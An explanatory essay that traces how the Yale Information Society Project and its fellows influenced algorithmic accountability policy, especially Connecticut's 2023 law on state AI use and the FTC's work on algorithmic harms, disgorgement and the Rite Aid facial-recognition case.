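# The influence of the Yale Information Society Project on algorithmic accountability policy

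## What the Information Society Project is and how its influence can be traced

The Information Society Project (ISP) is a research centre on law and technology at Yale Law School in New Haven, Connecticut. Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law, founded it in 1997 and still directs it. The ISP describes its growth from "a handful of people gathering to discuss internet governance" to an international community of scholars in a short history printed at the back of *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021), a white paper by Slaughter, Kopec and Batal.

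Balkin also directs Yale's Abrams Institute for Freedom of Expression and Knight Law and Media Program, according to the Knight Foundation's profile *Jack M. Balkin*, so even his own work needs care to attribute to the right body. The ISP has had several executive directors under him. Eddan Katz was the first, according to the World Economic Forum's page *eddan katz*. Rebecca Crootof held the title later, as Just Security's author page *Rebecca Crootof* shows, and Nikolas Guggenberger held it in 2021. Chinmayi Arun holds it now. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a similar institution where Arun is an affiliate, she convenes the ISP's lectures and lunches and leads its "resident and affiliated fellows".

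Resident fellows work in New Haven. The Information Society Project's 2025 call for applicants sought recent law and doctoral graduates who wanted academic careers. It offered $70,000 a year and expected at least two scholarly works and three full days a week on site. Yale Law School's *Information Society Project, Resident Fellowship* (2016) described much the same fellowship but offered $47,484. Some residents bring their own funding, and the ISP also takes visiting fellows. Affiliated fellows tend to have jobs elsewhere and can have little involvement with the ISP.

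The ISP gradually made automated decisions a priority. In December 2005 it held a symposium called "Regulating Search?", and it later hosted a conference on access to knowledge. In 2008 Laura DeNardis circulated *Seeking Yale ISP Fellows in Innovation and IP Reform*, a call for postdoctoral researchers on intellectual property. By 2016 the fellowship notice listed "Algorithmic Decisionmaking & Artificial Intelligence" as one of 25 research areas. In its 2025 call, the ISP especially encouraged two subjects, AI and another that included algorithmic governance.

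The ISP has also sought policy influence with outside funding. In 2019 the Knight Foundation, a large funder of journalism and media research, awarded Balkin $2 million for a project on governing the "digital public sphere". The project was to produce legal and policy recommendations, as Yale Alumni Magazine reported in *School Notes* (2019). Yale Law School has a white paper series on that subject, which Civic Tech Field Guide lists as *The Digital Public Sphere White Paper Series* (2022). In 2020 the ISP launched another, the Digital Future Whitepaper Series, led by visiting fellow Andrew Burt and sponsored by the software company Immuta.

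The ISP lists the Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic (the MFIA clinic) among its initiatives, and a third-party directory, DISARM's *Yale University*, describes the ISP as housing it. Students in the clinic give free legal help to people seeking government information or defending press freedom. Institutionally, the clinic's work can be credited to the ISP. But a records request by law students differs from an idea in a law review, so evidence that one mattered does little to show that the other did.

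### What algorithmic accountability asks for

In 2020 the International Baccalaureate, which runs a diploma for secondary-school students worldwide, cancelled its exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to predict the marks. The inputs included teachers' estimated grades and the school's past results, so a strong student at a school with a weak record was likely to lose marks. Slaughter and colleagues cite reports of students who lost scholarships or college places after unexpectedly low scores. Britain tried something similar for its A-level exams and withdrew the results after protests.

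That is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software made or largely informed. Algorithmic accountability is the demand that those who build or use such systems explain them, test them and answer for the harm they cause. For the exam marks, explaining the system would mean telling the student which inputs lowered the mark. Testing it would mean running the method on earlier years, before anyone's university place depended on it, to check whether able students at poor schools lost out. Answering for harm would mean correcting the mark, or at least making someone responsible for hearing the appeal.

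The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have required companies to assess their automated systems for accuracy, bias, privacy and security, and to fix the problems they found. A written review like this, usually done before a system goes into use, is called an impact assessment.

Scholars disagree about how to make algorithms accountable. In *Access to Algorithms*, Bloch-Wehba (2020) lists reverse engineering, impact statements and audits among the proposals. She observes that many of their supporters assume simple disclosure is hopeless, because trade-secret law protects the code and because the code would mean little to the person it affects. She replies that open-records law already gives the public a way to get information about the systems governments use, and that people can invoke it even if the algorithm did not harm them.

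### Whose work counts as the ISP's

Bloch-Wehba's article shows why influence is hard to attribute to the ISP. When it came out, she was an assistant professor at Drexel University and an affiliated fellow of the ISP, so it counts as work by a fellow during a fellowship. She thanks Balkin and ten other people for their comments, and lists the ISP as one of six places where she presented drafts. A Texas A&M University repository now distributes the article and gives her address there. Drexel, Yale and Texas A&M could each accurately include it in an annual report.

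The white paper by Slaughter and colleagues is tied much more closely to the ISP, which published it jointly with a Yale law journal. An ISP fellow also edited it. But Rebecca Kelly Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, and she wrote the paper with two people from her office. Even in this very clear case of ISP work, the ideas may have come more from the agency than from Yale.

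Ignacio Cofone has one of the looser connections to the ISP. He is a professor at Oxford who previously held a research chair at McGill University, and Georgetown Law lists him as an affiliated fellow at both the ISP and the Quebec AI Institute. If a regulator adopted one of his ideas, this biography alone would not show that the ISP contributed to it, and Oxford and McGill would have a stronger claim to credit.

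People also move along this scale. Crootof went from executive director to affiliated fellow, and by the time CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, published its page *Dr. Rebecca Crootof*, she was also consulting for a defence research institute and sitting on a CNAS task force on AI. Arun runs the ISP and also belongs to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the *Scholars Council*, an advisory group at the New York research institute Data & Society. Crediting the ISP with every affiliate's successes would attribute a good part of American technology policy to it, and the same method would credit Harvard with the work of many of the same people. It is therefore necessary to establish when and how someone was affiliated before crediting the ISP with their work.

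### Four kinds of evidence

With authorship settled, influence leaves traces of roughly four kinds, and they differ a good deal in strength.

- An official document cites the work. This shows that somebody in the office knew of it, or at least knew that it would look right in a footnote. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) cautions that there is no clear evidence that all the research cited in policy documents is relevant to them.
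- An official publishes through the ISP. Contact is certain here. The direction of influence is open, since the official may have arrived with the ideas already formed and needed only an outlet.
- A former fellow takes a public post, or testifies. The person certainly carries what they learned. They also carry everything they learned elsewhere.
- A legal text adopts the idea, or better still the wording. A distinctive phrase that appears in an article and then in a bill is hard to put down to chance. Ordinary words such as "transparency" prove very little, as dozens of groups were using them.

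Testimony shows that a committee was willing to listen to a witness, but not whose argument persuaded the senators, so it is less direct evidence of influence than it seems. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 and sorts the witnesses by sector. At the third hearing, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, appeared alongside the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia and a witness from Microsoft. The sectors also overlap, and the study places Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, both professors, in both academia and the technology industry.

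### What the citation studies can and cannot show

Citations can at least be counted. The largest recent count, *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026), covers about 17.5 million documents in Overton, a commercial index of policy documents from governments, think tanks and international bodies. Overton's software searches each text for strings that look like references and matches them to scholarly works through their DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers register for articles. Only 7.7% of the documents contained any scholarly references, though one contained 14,633.

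So we can infer almost nothing from a missing citation. More than nine in ten policy documents cite no scholarship, though the drafters of many had presumably read some. This method undercounts law more than most fields, because many American law reviews do not register DOIs and references to articles without one would be missed. Laws also rarely have footnotes. Relying on Overton alone would probably understate the ISP's influence.

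Counting by article instead shows that few publications are cited in policy documents. A policy brief reproduced in *Sci2Pol* (2025), a paper on training language models to write such briefs, summarises a study that matched 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 against Overton. Policy documents had cited 3.9% of them. The share was 12.34% in the social sciences and humanities and 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. It was also higher for publications from 2010 (6.47%) than for those from 2019 (0.78%), apparently mostly because policy citations take time to appear.

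If about one in eight publications in the social sciences and humanities is mentioned somewhere in the policy literature, then a single citation of an ISP article is a modest distinction and weak evidence of influence. The percentages also depend heavily on the index. Two earlier studies reviewed by Murat and colleagues used a rival database, Altmetric, and found that policy documents had cited 0.32% and 1.12% of papers. None of these counts separates out AI policy, so they give no usable baseline for algorithmic accountability.

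### Whether the policy would have come anyway

A law that cites an article and borrows its wording might still have passed if the article had never been written. Whether it would have is harder to determine than whether the law drew on the article, and counting references cannot settle it.

Massachusetts shows how many groups can try to influence the same policy. In 2019 its legislature took evidence on proposals to study how the state government used algorithms. Strassner (2019), then a student in Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, listed written submissions from the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and a joint group that included the AI Now Institute and Data for Black Lives. Researchers from MIT, Northeastern, Stanford and Suffolk also wrote, and fourteen people, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, sent a single submission. Two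 of the people named, Elisa Celis and Nisheeth Vishnoi, are identified with Yale University but not with the ISP. So many people and groups asked for similar things that the legislators would probably have heard much the same case without almost any one of the submissions.

One of the closest things to a controlled study of academic influence on AI policy is an evaluation of a different programme, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. This joint project of the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab raised $26 million and made grants to 39 organisations between 2017 and 2022. At the funders' request, Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) reviewed more than 200 documents, surveyed the grantees and carried out 30 interviews. One in three grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies through activities such as testimony, briefings and advisory groups. One in four linked explicit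 changes in policy or practice to their work.

Those figures are informative but need discounting, because they rest largely on grantees' own reports and there was no comparison group. Every change in the public sector was American and local. Several of the clearest examples, including a surveillance-oversight law in New York City and two court rulings on the use of AI against defendants, came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an advocacy group, although universities and other academic institutions had received 80% of the money. Eighteen percent of the grantees reported no effect beyond their own publications and events. An academic centre with one or two documented changes in law would be doing rather well by this standard.

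Journalists also have a claim to credit for influencing policy, and their work sometimes prompts the scholarship. Bloch-Wehba says that Lauren Kirchner and Julia Angwin, who had been reporters at ProPublica, brought the problem of secret algorithms to her attention, and she had represented ProPublica in a case over software that interprets DNA evidence. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* describes a more deliberate effort by journalists to influence policy in 2026–27, in which nine reporters learn to audit algorithms and must each plan how to get the findings to policymakers.

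Industry pushes in the opposite direction with far more money. Etulain and colleagues concede that donors cannot match what companies and large governments spend on AI. They also found company representatives harder to reach and less willing to say that a grantee's work had informed them. In *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson* (Hendrix and Tucker, 2026), Tech Policy Press editor Justin Hendrix opened a public discussion by asking why so many years of talk about technology's problems had not produced laws that keep the companies in check. If Hendrix is right, an account of academic influence should first explain why there is so little law to attribute to it.

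Some contributions are harder to replace than others, though. A commissioner could publish a paper in another journal, but a government record that only one clinic had obtained would have fewer substitutes. So would a legal concept that one professor had named and developed, such as Balkin's "information fiduciary", a company that owes duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to the people whose data it holds. The case that the ISP made a difference is strongest where a legislature used such a record or concept soon after it appeared.

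## Due process, transparency and Connecticut's law on government AI

Connecticut passed a law on state agencies' use of AI in June 2023, seventeen months after students in the MFIA clinic reported how little those agencies would tell them about their algorithms. This law is the statute that the ISP's work is most likely to have shaped. The legal argument behind the students' requests is older and starts with the right to notice and a hearing.

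### How software wears down notice and hearing

In 2016 Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, learned that the state would cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Her condition had not changed, but the state had begun using an algorithm to allocate care, as clinic student Sruthi Venkatachalam recounted in CT Mirror (2022). To contest the cut, Dobbs would have needed to know which fact or rule had produced it.

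Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) explains why people in this position so often lose. Due process is the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures, normally notice and a chance to be heard, before it takes away liberty or property. Benefits such as Medicaid count as property. Proper notice tells people what the agency plans to do and gives its evidence and reasoning. Citron found that benefit systems in California and Texas had cut people off without warning. She also found notices that gave hardly any reasons, often because the software kept no record of how it had reached its result.

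A hearing may not help much, because the hearing officer may have the "automation bias" Citron describes, a tendency to trust a computer's answer even against contrary evidence. The usual rules disqualify an officer who has a personal tie to the claimant, but not one who trusts the software too much. An expert could examine the code, but that is expensive. American courts decide how much procedure the government owes under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the person's stake and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government, so one family's food stamps will rarely justify the expert's fee.

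Citron answers that courts count the benefits wrongly. Suppose the expert costs $50,000, a wrongly cut benefit is worth $5,000, and there is a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault in the code. For a single claimant the expected gain is $500, so the request fails. If the same fault would affect 1,000 claimants, the expected gain is $500,000, ten times the cost. Repeating a software repair costs almost nothing, whereas ordinary hearings must be paid for each time. That recurring expense to schools worried the Supreme Court when it refused suspended pupils full hearings in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975).

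Programmers can also change the law without meaning to. Colorado's benefits system had caseworkers ask whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", a question found in neither federal nor state policy. Agencies normally have to publish a draft of a new rule and take public comments, but the public had no chance to comment on this one.

Citron proposed that every system keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each small step in a decision. Hearing officers would get training on automation bias and would have to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer. Vendors would release their source code. Agencies would test the software on made-up cases with known correct answers, both before launch and whenever policy changed.

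None of this was ISP work. Citron was then an assistant professor at the University of Maryland and presented the draft there, at Stetson's law school and at Harvard's Berkman Center. The Texas Law Review's author archive lists her as an ISP affiliate fellow, but it also lists a named chair at Maryland that she did not yet hold in 2008.

### Trade secrets and the Loomis case

Citron's remedies depend on someone outside the agency being able to examine the system. But governments buy many of these systems from private companies, which treat how the systems work as a trade secret.

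Eric Loomis faced this problem in Wisconsin. The judge who sentenced him had seen a score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the vendor would not disclose how the software weighed its inputs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the facts behind the score and that the score only advised a judge who had other grounds for the sentence. The first reason is rather weak, since a defendant can confirm that the software has the right number of past arrests and still not know how much each one counted. The second could excuse many other systems, because officials can describe almost any system as advice to a human.

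Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies should not be able to use trade-secret privilege to keep evidence from criminal defendants. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would have put much the same rule into federal law. Representative Mark Takano introduced it in three successive Congresses from 2019, and none passed it. The resemblance makes Wexler's influence plausible but does not establish it. Wexler has a Yale law degree, but that alone does not show that the ISP shaped her argument.

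In most of the cases Bloch-Wehba collects, the people affected fared better than Loomis did. In disputes over health care, education and welfare, courts repeatedly held that people must be able to find out the standards behind a decision and challenge it. But those people were often poor and had to sue, whereas a reporter or a law student can file a records request. Bloch-Wehba adds that records law casts doubt on contracts in which an agency promises a vendor secrecy, and that it can require agencies to publish their policies without being asked. Her fellowship at the time gives the ISP a fair claim to some credit for this argument. The clinic's requests in Connecticut came close to testing it, though the students probably didn't need the article to think of filing them.

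### Harms that no single case reveals

Amazon once built a program to predict which job applicants would make good employees. According to the Connecticut Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Civil Rights Implications of Algorithms* (2023), the program was trained on ten years of data about the company's own staff, few of whom were women, and it screened women out. With full notice and a fair hearing, a rejected applicant might have learned that the program had scored her low, but not that it scored women low in general, because that takes figures on many applicants. Individual hearings therefore seem a poor tool against the harm people fear most from these systems.

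In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) make the related argument that scholars need to get past a narrow focus on constitutional law, because administrative law is much more likely to shape how agencies use algorithms.

Citron has a reasonable reply to both points. Much of her article is about administrative law, and testing a system before launch protects everyone it will judge, including people who would never ask for a hearing. One successful challenge can also lead to a repair that helps every later claimant. Outsiders cannot measure bias without records, so telling people only that an algorithm exists would do very little. The reply therefore depends on the agency repairing the code after losing one case and on disclosures detailed enough to test.

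### What the clinic asked Connecticut's agencies

The clinic sent requests to the state's child welfare agency, its education department and its Department of Administrative Services, which handles much of the state's hiring. It asked what the agencies' algorithms did and how they had been acquired and tested. It also wanted to see how much of this information it could get under existing law. No agency answered in full, and all three told the clinic that their algorithms were proprietary, according to Inside Investigator's *Government's use of algorithms subject of new report, pending legislation*.

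The child welfare algorithm was meant to predict which children were at risk of death or serious injury. Connecticut signed a no-bid contract for it in 2016, according to DesRoches (2022), a Quinnipiac University professor who wrote about the clinic's findings. A product from the same companies, used in Chicago, wrongly flagged 4,100 children as almost certain to be killed or injured. Connecticut ended its contract in late 2019, so the system was no longer in use when the white paper appeared in January 2022.

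CT News Junkie's *Shedding Light on Algorithms* (2023), citing the white paper, reported that the education department had spent more than $650,000 on an algorithm to place pupils in Hartford schools. The algorithm was a version of Gale–Shapley deferred acceptance, which economists have taught for decades. Each pupil applies to a first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils then apply to their next choice, possibly displacing someone, until nobody has an application left to make. Although this general method was public, a parent would also need to know how the state set the priorities and broke ties. The department refused requests for the source code and for an account of how the system worked.

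Accounts of the hiring request conflict. Inside Investigator reported both that the Department of Administrative Services never responded and that it withheld most of the documents as trade secrets. Venkatachalam, a clinic member, wrote in CT Mirror that the department refused after months of waiting, saying that the vendor's trade secrets protected the algorithm. Venkatachalam's account is probably more reliable.

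Venkatachalam's article also proposed a remedy: laws requiring agencies to assess an algorithm's effects on fairness and bias and to publish the results, which could be done without revealing the vendor's code. The proposal was modeled on Canada's directive on automated decisions, so the clinic was passing on an idea that another government had already adopted.

### From the white paper to the Act

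The advisory committee, whose unpaid citizen members advise the federal civil rights agency, took up the subject that autumn. Venkatachalam testified on 8 September 2022, on a panel with DesRoches, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three other experts. The following February, the Connecticut Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2023) issued preliminary recommendations. The Nashua Telegraph's *Panel* (2023) reported that the committee had pointed to the Yale findings about agencies' incomplete answers.

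The clinic clearly reached the committee, but how much it contributed is less certain. In its final report, approved unanimously on 16 March 2023, the committee credited Venkatachalam with material on biased hiring and tenant screening, and with an account of a sentencing case that matches Loomis. It did not cite the white paper, and neither Citron nor Bloch-Wehba appears in the footnotes. For its passages on trade secrets in Connecticut, the committee relied on DesRoches and on Colleen Murphy, who ran the state's Freedom of Information Commission. DesRoches had presumably learned some of this from the clinic, but Murphy's office heard records disputes itself.

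On 7 June 2023, Governor Ned Lamont signed the Connecticut General Assembly's Public Act 23-16, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy*. The act included some of what the committee wanted.

| What the committee recommended | What the Act did |
|---|---|
| A public list of agencies using automated decisions | A yearly public inventory of AI systems |
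| Checks on a system's design before use | An impact assessment before use, covering unlawful discrimination and disparate impact |
| Frequent independent audits with published results | Continuing assessments by a state department, with no duty to publish them |
| An opt-out and an appeal to a human, or a public reason why an opt-out is impossible | Nothing |
| Open-records law that expressly covers algorithms | Nothing |
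| A role in monitoring for the groups most at risk | Nothing |
| A ban on sharing or selling personal data | A duty on state contractors to follow the existing consumer privacy law |

For each system, the inventory must give the name and vendor, a general description, whether the system made or informed decisions, and whether an impact assessment was done before it was put into use. This only partly answers the clinic's questions, because the inventory doesn't have to include what a system cost or what its assessment found. The law also doesn't require anyone to tell a person like Dobbs that software played a part in the decision, and it doesn't include the audit trails or the training for hearing officers that Citron proposed.

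The Act also leaves the trade secret exemption unchanged, although it was the clinic's main grievance. Senator James Maroney, who co-chaired the committee handling the bill, told CT Examiner (*CT Seeks Stricter AI Regulations After Federal Report Suggests Algorithm Bias*, 2023) that changing records law went beyond the bill's scope. A different committee would have had to do it. The clinic's most distinctive demand therefore failed at least partly because of how the legislature divides its work.

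### What the inventory left out

In May 2026, the inventory from the Connecticut Department of Administrative Services had 28 entries. Many were office products such as Microsoft Teams, Grammarly and Canva. The department marked all 28 as having had an impact assessment. It marked only one, a cybersecurity product from CrowdStrike, as making or informing decisions.

Several of the other 27 look wrongly marked. One product grades how likely the Insurance Department's debtors are to pay, from A to D. Another looks for fraud in claims to the state treasurer, and a third scores pupils' answers on practice tests, though teachers can override it. The Act covers systems that merely "inform" a decision, and a payment grade seems to have no other purpose. In some of these entries, the department stressed that a person makes the final decision. The Wisconsin court had used similar reasoning in Loomis,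 and in Connecticut this reasoning seems to be why almost no systems are marked in the one column that would alert the public.

The assessment column, which records whether a system was assessed before it came into use, is also doubtful. It is marked "Yes" for Microsoft Office, which the state had presumably been using long before the Act. Agencies do not have to publish the assessments, so outsiders cannot easily tell what a "Yes" involved.

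Neither the school placement algorithm nor a hiring algorithm is on the list. The state may have stopped using them. The school placement algorithm may instead fall outside the legal definition. Press accounts in April 2023 described a bill that would inventory "automated systems", while the final Act covers systems that "employ artificial intelligence". Officials could plausibly leave out Gale–Shapley because it follows fixed steps and does not learn. But the department did list a tool that automatically phones on-call staff when a computer system fails, which suggests it interpreted "artificial intelligence" broadly.

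The legislature also gave the inventory and the continuing assessments to the Department of Administrative Services, which had refused the clinic's request about hiring. An independent body might have marked some of these systems differently. Maroney had said an outside party would be the ideal assessor, but the bill was estimated to cost $3.6 million over two years, and its supporters were looking for savings.

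### Who else could take the credit

The Act names only one outside policy document, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. The Blueprint's principles called for safe systems, protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice with an explanation, and a human alternative. The legislature told a working group to study the Blueprint and advise on a Connecticut version, which postponed action on notice and a human alternative, the two principles closest to due process. Four of the group's ten voting seats went to representatives of the AI industry or its trade associations.

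The Blueprint reached Connecticut partly through the same hearing as the clinic's work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who co-wrote it, sat on the September 2022 panel with Venkatachalam and spoke again when the committee presented its report in April 2023. By then the bill had left Maroney's committee, so the final report can have done little to prompt it, but the February recommendations came early enough to influence it.

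Connecticut also had a model in Vermont, which passed a law in 2022 ordering an inventory of its automated decision systems. Maroney had steered Connecticut's consumer privacy law through the legislature that same year, and regulating AI was a natural next step. Republicans wanted to hold government to the privacy rules that bound private companies, which probably explains the Act's clause on contractors better than any work from Yale does.

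The Act would probably have passed in a similar form without the clinic. The students' most useful contribution was local evidence that neither Vermont nor the White House could have supplied, namely the price of the school placement system and a record of refusals by named Connecticut agencies. Part of this evidence was also available elsewhere. CT News Junkie reported that the broadcaster CT Public had also asked how the school algorithm worked and been refused, and that a case over the refusals was before the Freedom of Information Commission while the legislature considered the bill.

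## The Federal Trade Commission and algorithmic harms

The FTC protects consumers and, alongside the Justice Department, enforces competition law. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers, and unfair if it causes them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

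Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale proposed in *The Scored Society* (2014) that the FTC should oversee the companies that score people for lenders, employers and insurers. Citron's earlier work on technological due process concerned government agencies, which must follow the Constitution. The Constitution does not require a credit bureau to give people a hearing, so a regulator would have to protect them. FTC technologists would inspect the data, source code and programmers' notes, and test the scores for bias and arbitrary results. People could contest a score and use a tool to see how changes such as paying off a credit card would affect it.

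Pasquale, like Citron, taught at the University of Maryland and has been an affiliated fellow of the ISP, so the ISP can claim modest credit for the idea. Slaughter's white paper shows little sign that the FTC took it up. The paper cites Citron and Pasquale's article once, in a footnote about the secrecy of commercial models, and does not mention its plan for the FTC. Slaughter and her colleagues propose that companies audit themselves, whereas Citron and Pasquale wanted the agency to inspect the systems.

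### Six kinds of harm

The white paper starts with three design mistakes, including faulty inputs and faulty conclusions. Faulty inputs are skewed or unrepresentative data. In 2020, for example, exam marks held strong pupils back because of their schools' past results. Faulty conclusions are bad inferences, regardless of the quality of the data. For example, one company claimed to rate job applicants on more than sixty traits, including "cultured", from a thirty-second video.

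The more serious example, of a failure to test, is an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used patients' predicted future costs to estimate how ill they were. White patients spend more on health care than equally sick Black patients, so the algorithm ranked white patients as needier. Researchers found the error by comparing about 40,000 white and 6,000 Black patients at one hospital. They estimated that the error had cut the number of Black patients picked for extra care by more than half. The manufacturer then worked with them to reduce the bias by 84%.

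The other three harms can come from software that works as intended:

- Proxy discrimination is sorting people by a neutral-looking trait that tracks race, sex or another protected category. In one experiment, researchers asked Facebook to show three job adverts to the same audience. The lumber job went to an audience that was 90% male, the supermarket job to one that was 85% female and the taxi job to one that was 75% Black.
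- "Surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term, is the business of collecting personal data to capture attention and sell it. YouTube's recommendations could lead toddlers from harmless cartoons to violent or lewd imitations, and each view earned the platform money.
- Threats to competition include collusion between pricing algorithms and prices fitted to each buyer. The recruitment site ZipRecruiter replaced a flat $99 fee with prices based on what customers said in a survey, and its profits rose by 84%.

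ZipRecruiter is an awkward example, because most of its customers ended up paying less. Slaughter worried that better predictions would eventually let sellers charge each person the most they would pay. The categories also overlap, and Slaughter and colleagues treat the hospital algorithm as proxy discrimination too. They offer the list as a way to match problems to legal powers, which is probably its best use.

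They also do not assume that people would do better than algorithms. In one study of home-purchase loans, Black and Latino borrowers paid interest rates 0.079 percentage points higher than other borrowers did when the lender was face-to-face, and 0.053 points higher when the lender was algorithmic.

### Laws the FTC already had

Slaughter's main legal argument was that the FTC could act on much of this without waiting for Congress. If a company claims without evidence that its software can identify the best job candidates, the FTC can treat that claim as deception. Secretly collecting sensitive data to feed an algorithm could be an unfair practice, as could using an algorithm to deny people an opportunity because of their race or sex.

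More specific laws cover background reports and children's data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile these reports to take reasonable steps to make them accurate, and the FTC had already used it against automated tenant screening. People turned down because of such a report must receive a notice, but the notice, like an individual hearing, covers only their own case. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act limits the collection of data from children under thirteen. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions about their business without accusing them of anything.

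The most original suggestion concerned self-testing under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Outside mortgage lending, the act's regulations generally stop lenders from asking about race or sex, but they make an exception for lenders testing their own decisions for bias. Slaughter and colleagues found that hardly any lenders used the exception, possibly for fear that the results would become evidence against them. They wanted enforcers to treat self-testing as a sign of good faith and the lack of it as a sign of indifference.

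### Deleting the algorithm

If a company trains a model on photographs it had no right to use, deleting only the photographs leaves it with the model, which may be more valuable. Algorithmic disgorgement means ordering the company to delete the model as well. Slaughter and colleagues derive the FTC's authority to do this from its general power to fit a remedy to the violation, and argue that such orders would deter other companies from similar violations.

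The white paper's main example was Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it would apply facial recognition to their pictures, and had kept pictures after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the pictures and any facial-recognition models developed with them. The commissioners, under a Republican chair, accepted the settlement unanimously in January 2021, seven months before the paper came out.

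An even earlier FTC order, from December 2019, required Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, to delete algorithms derived from that data. So Yale got the idea from the FTC. The white paper gave the remedy a rationale that others could cite, and perhaps made the remedy's name better known.

Disgorgement, as Slaughter and colleagues describe it, punishes the illegal collection of data, which leaves out biased algorithms that learned from data the company was entitled to use. It probably would not have applied to Amazon's hiring program, which learned from the company's own files.

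### Rules and new laws

Enforcement cases come after the harm, so Slaughter also wanted the FTC to write a rule under section 18 of the FTC Act. The rule could require transparency, fairness and accountability in automated decisions, including regular audits and a way to correct mistakes. The procedure is slow because the FTC must publish an advance notice and take comments before it proposes a rule, notify Congress, show that the practice is widespread and hold hearings on disputed facts. In July 2021 the FTC removed some extra steps that it had added itself. A rule could still forbid only practices that were already unfair or deceptive, so a narrow reading of the statute would limit what the rule could cover.

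Slaughter looked to Congress for anything beyond that. Besides the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the white paper backs the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, a bill from Senator Maria Cantwell and others that would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data. Slaughter thought a moratorium might be necessary for some especially risky uses.

### Which way the ideas ran

Slaughter had already made most of this case at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 24 January 2020, in a speech also called "Algorithms and Economic Justice". The speech covered four of the six harms, in the same order and largely with the same examples. It also included the proposals on self-testing, the section 18 rule and both bills, as well as the admission that unfairness is "an imperfect tool".

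In the white paper, Slaughter added surveillance capitalism, competition, children's privacy, section 6(b) studies and disgorgement to the topics she had covered in the speech. Much of the added material stems from the FTC's own work. Slaughter had dissented in 2019 from a settlement with YouTube over children's data. In December 2020, the FTC opened a section 6(b) study of nine social media and video companies. Slaughter was the agency's acting chair from January to June 2021.

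The footnotes add little evidence of the ISP's influence. Slaughter and colleagues cite Citron a second time, for an article on deepfakes, and two articles co-written by Andrew Selbst, who has been a visiting fellow of the ISP. For surveillance capitalism they rely on Zuboff and also cite Julie Cohen of Georgetown and Amy Kapczynski of Yale Law School. They do not cite Balkin.

In the acknowledgements, Slaughter thanks Andrew Burt, the ISP and the student editors for "careful edits and thoughtful guidance", after a much longer list of FTC staff and offices. The series' sponsor, Immuta, appears only in a note on the closing pages. It sells software for controlling access to data and could gain from stricter rules, but so much of the argument was already in the 2020 speech that a sponsor had little room to shape it. The ISP provided Slaughter with an editor and a respectable place to publish,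 but there is little evidence that her ideas came from it.

### The rule that never came

In August 2022 the FTC took the first step towards a rule on "commercial surveillance and data security" by issuing an advance notice. Commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines, with Slaughter in the majority. The notice contained 95 questions, including how common algorithmic errors were, whether companies should have to prevent them and how the agency should measure discrimination.

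This closely resembles what Slaughter had proposed, but others had asked for something similar. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, petitioned the FTC for a rule on AI in February 2020. In July 2021, President Biden issued an executive order encouraging the agency to write rules on data collection and surveillance. Lina Khan, who had become chair the month before, also wanted to use rulemaking more. Slaughter's vote probably mattered more than her article, since one more vote against would have blocked the notice.

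Khan left in early 2025 without having got as far as a proposed rule.

### Rite Aid

The FTC had more success with a single company. In December 2023 it accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of using facial recognition unfairly in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. Rite Aid had built a database of tens of thousands of images of people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. Many of the images were of poor quality, taken from security cameras or employees' phones. When the software matched a customer to an image, it alerted staff, who might follow the customer, search them, order them to leave or call the police.

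The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches, one of which led staff to search an eleven-year-old girl. In another case, a single image triggered more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. False matches were more likely in areas with large Black or Asian populations. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had set no effective standard for image quality, had trained staff poorly and had not tracked how often the alerts were wrong.

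The unfairness test fits these facts rather well. A false accusation in front of other shoppers is a real injury, customers could not avoid cameras they did not know were scanning their faces, and a system this unreliable had few benefits to outweigh the harm. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected, along with any models or algorithms derived from them. If Rite Aid later used another automated system to identify customers, it would have to test the system, tell people about it and shut it down if the company could not control the risks.

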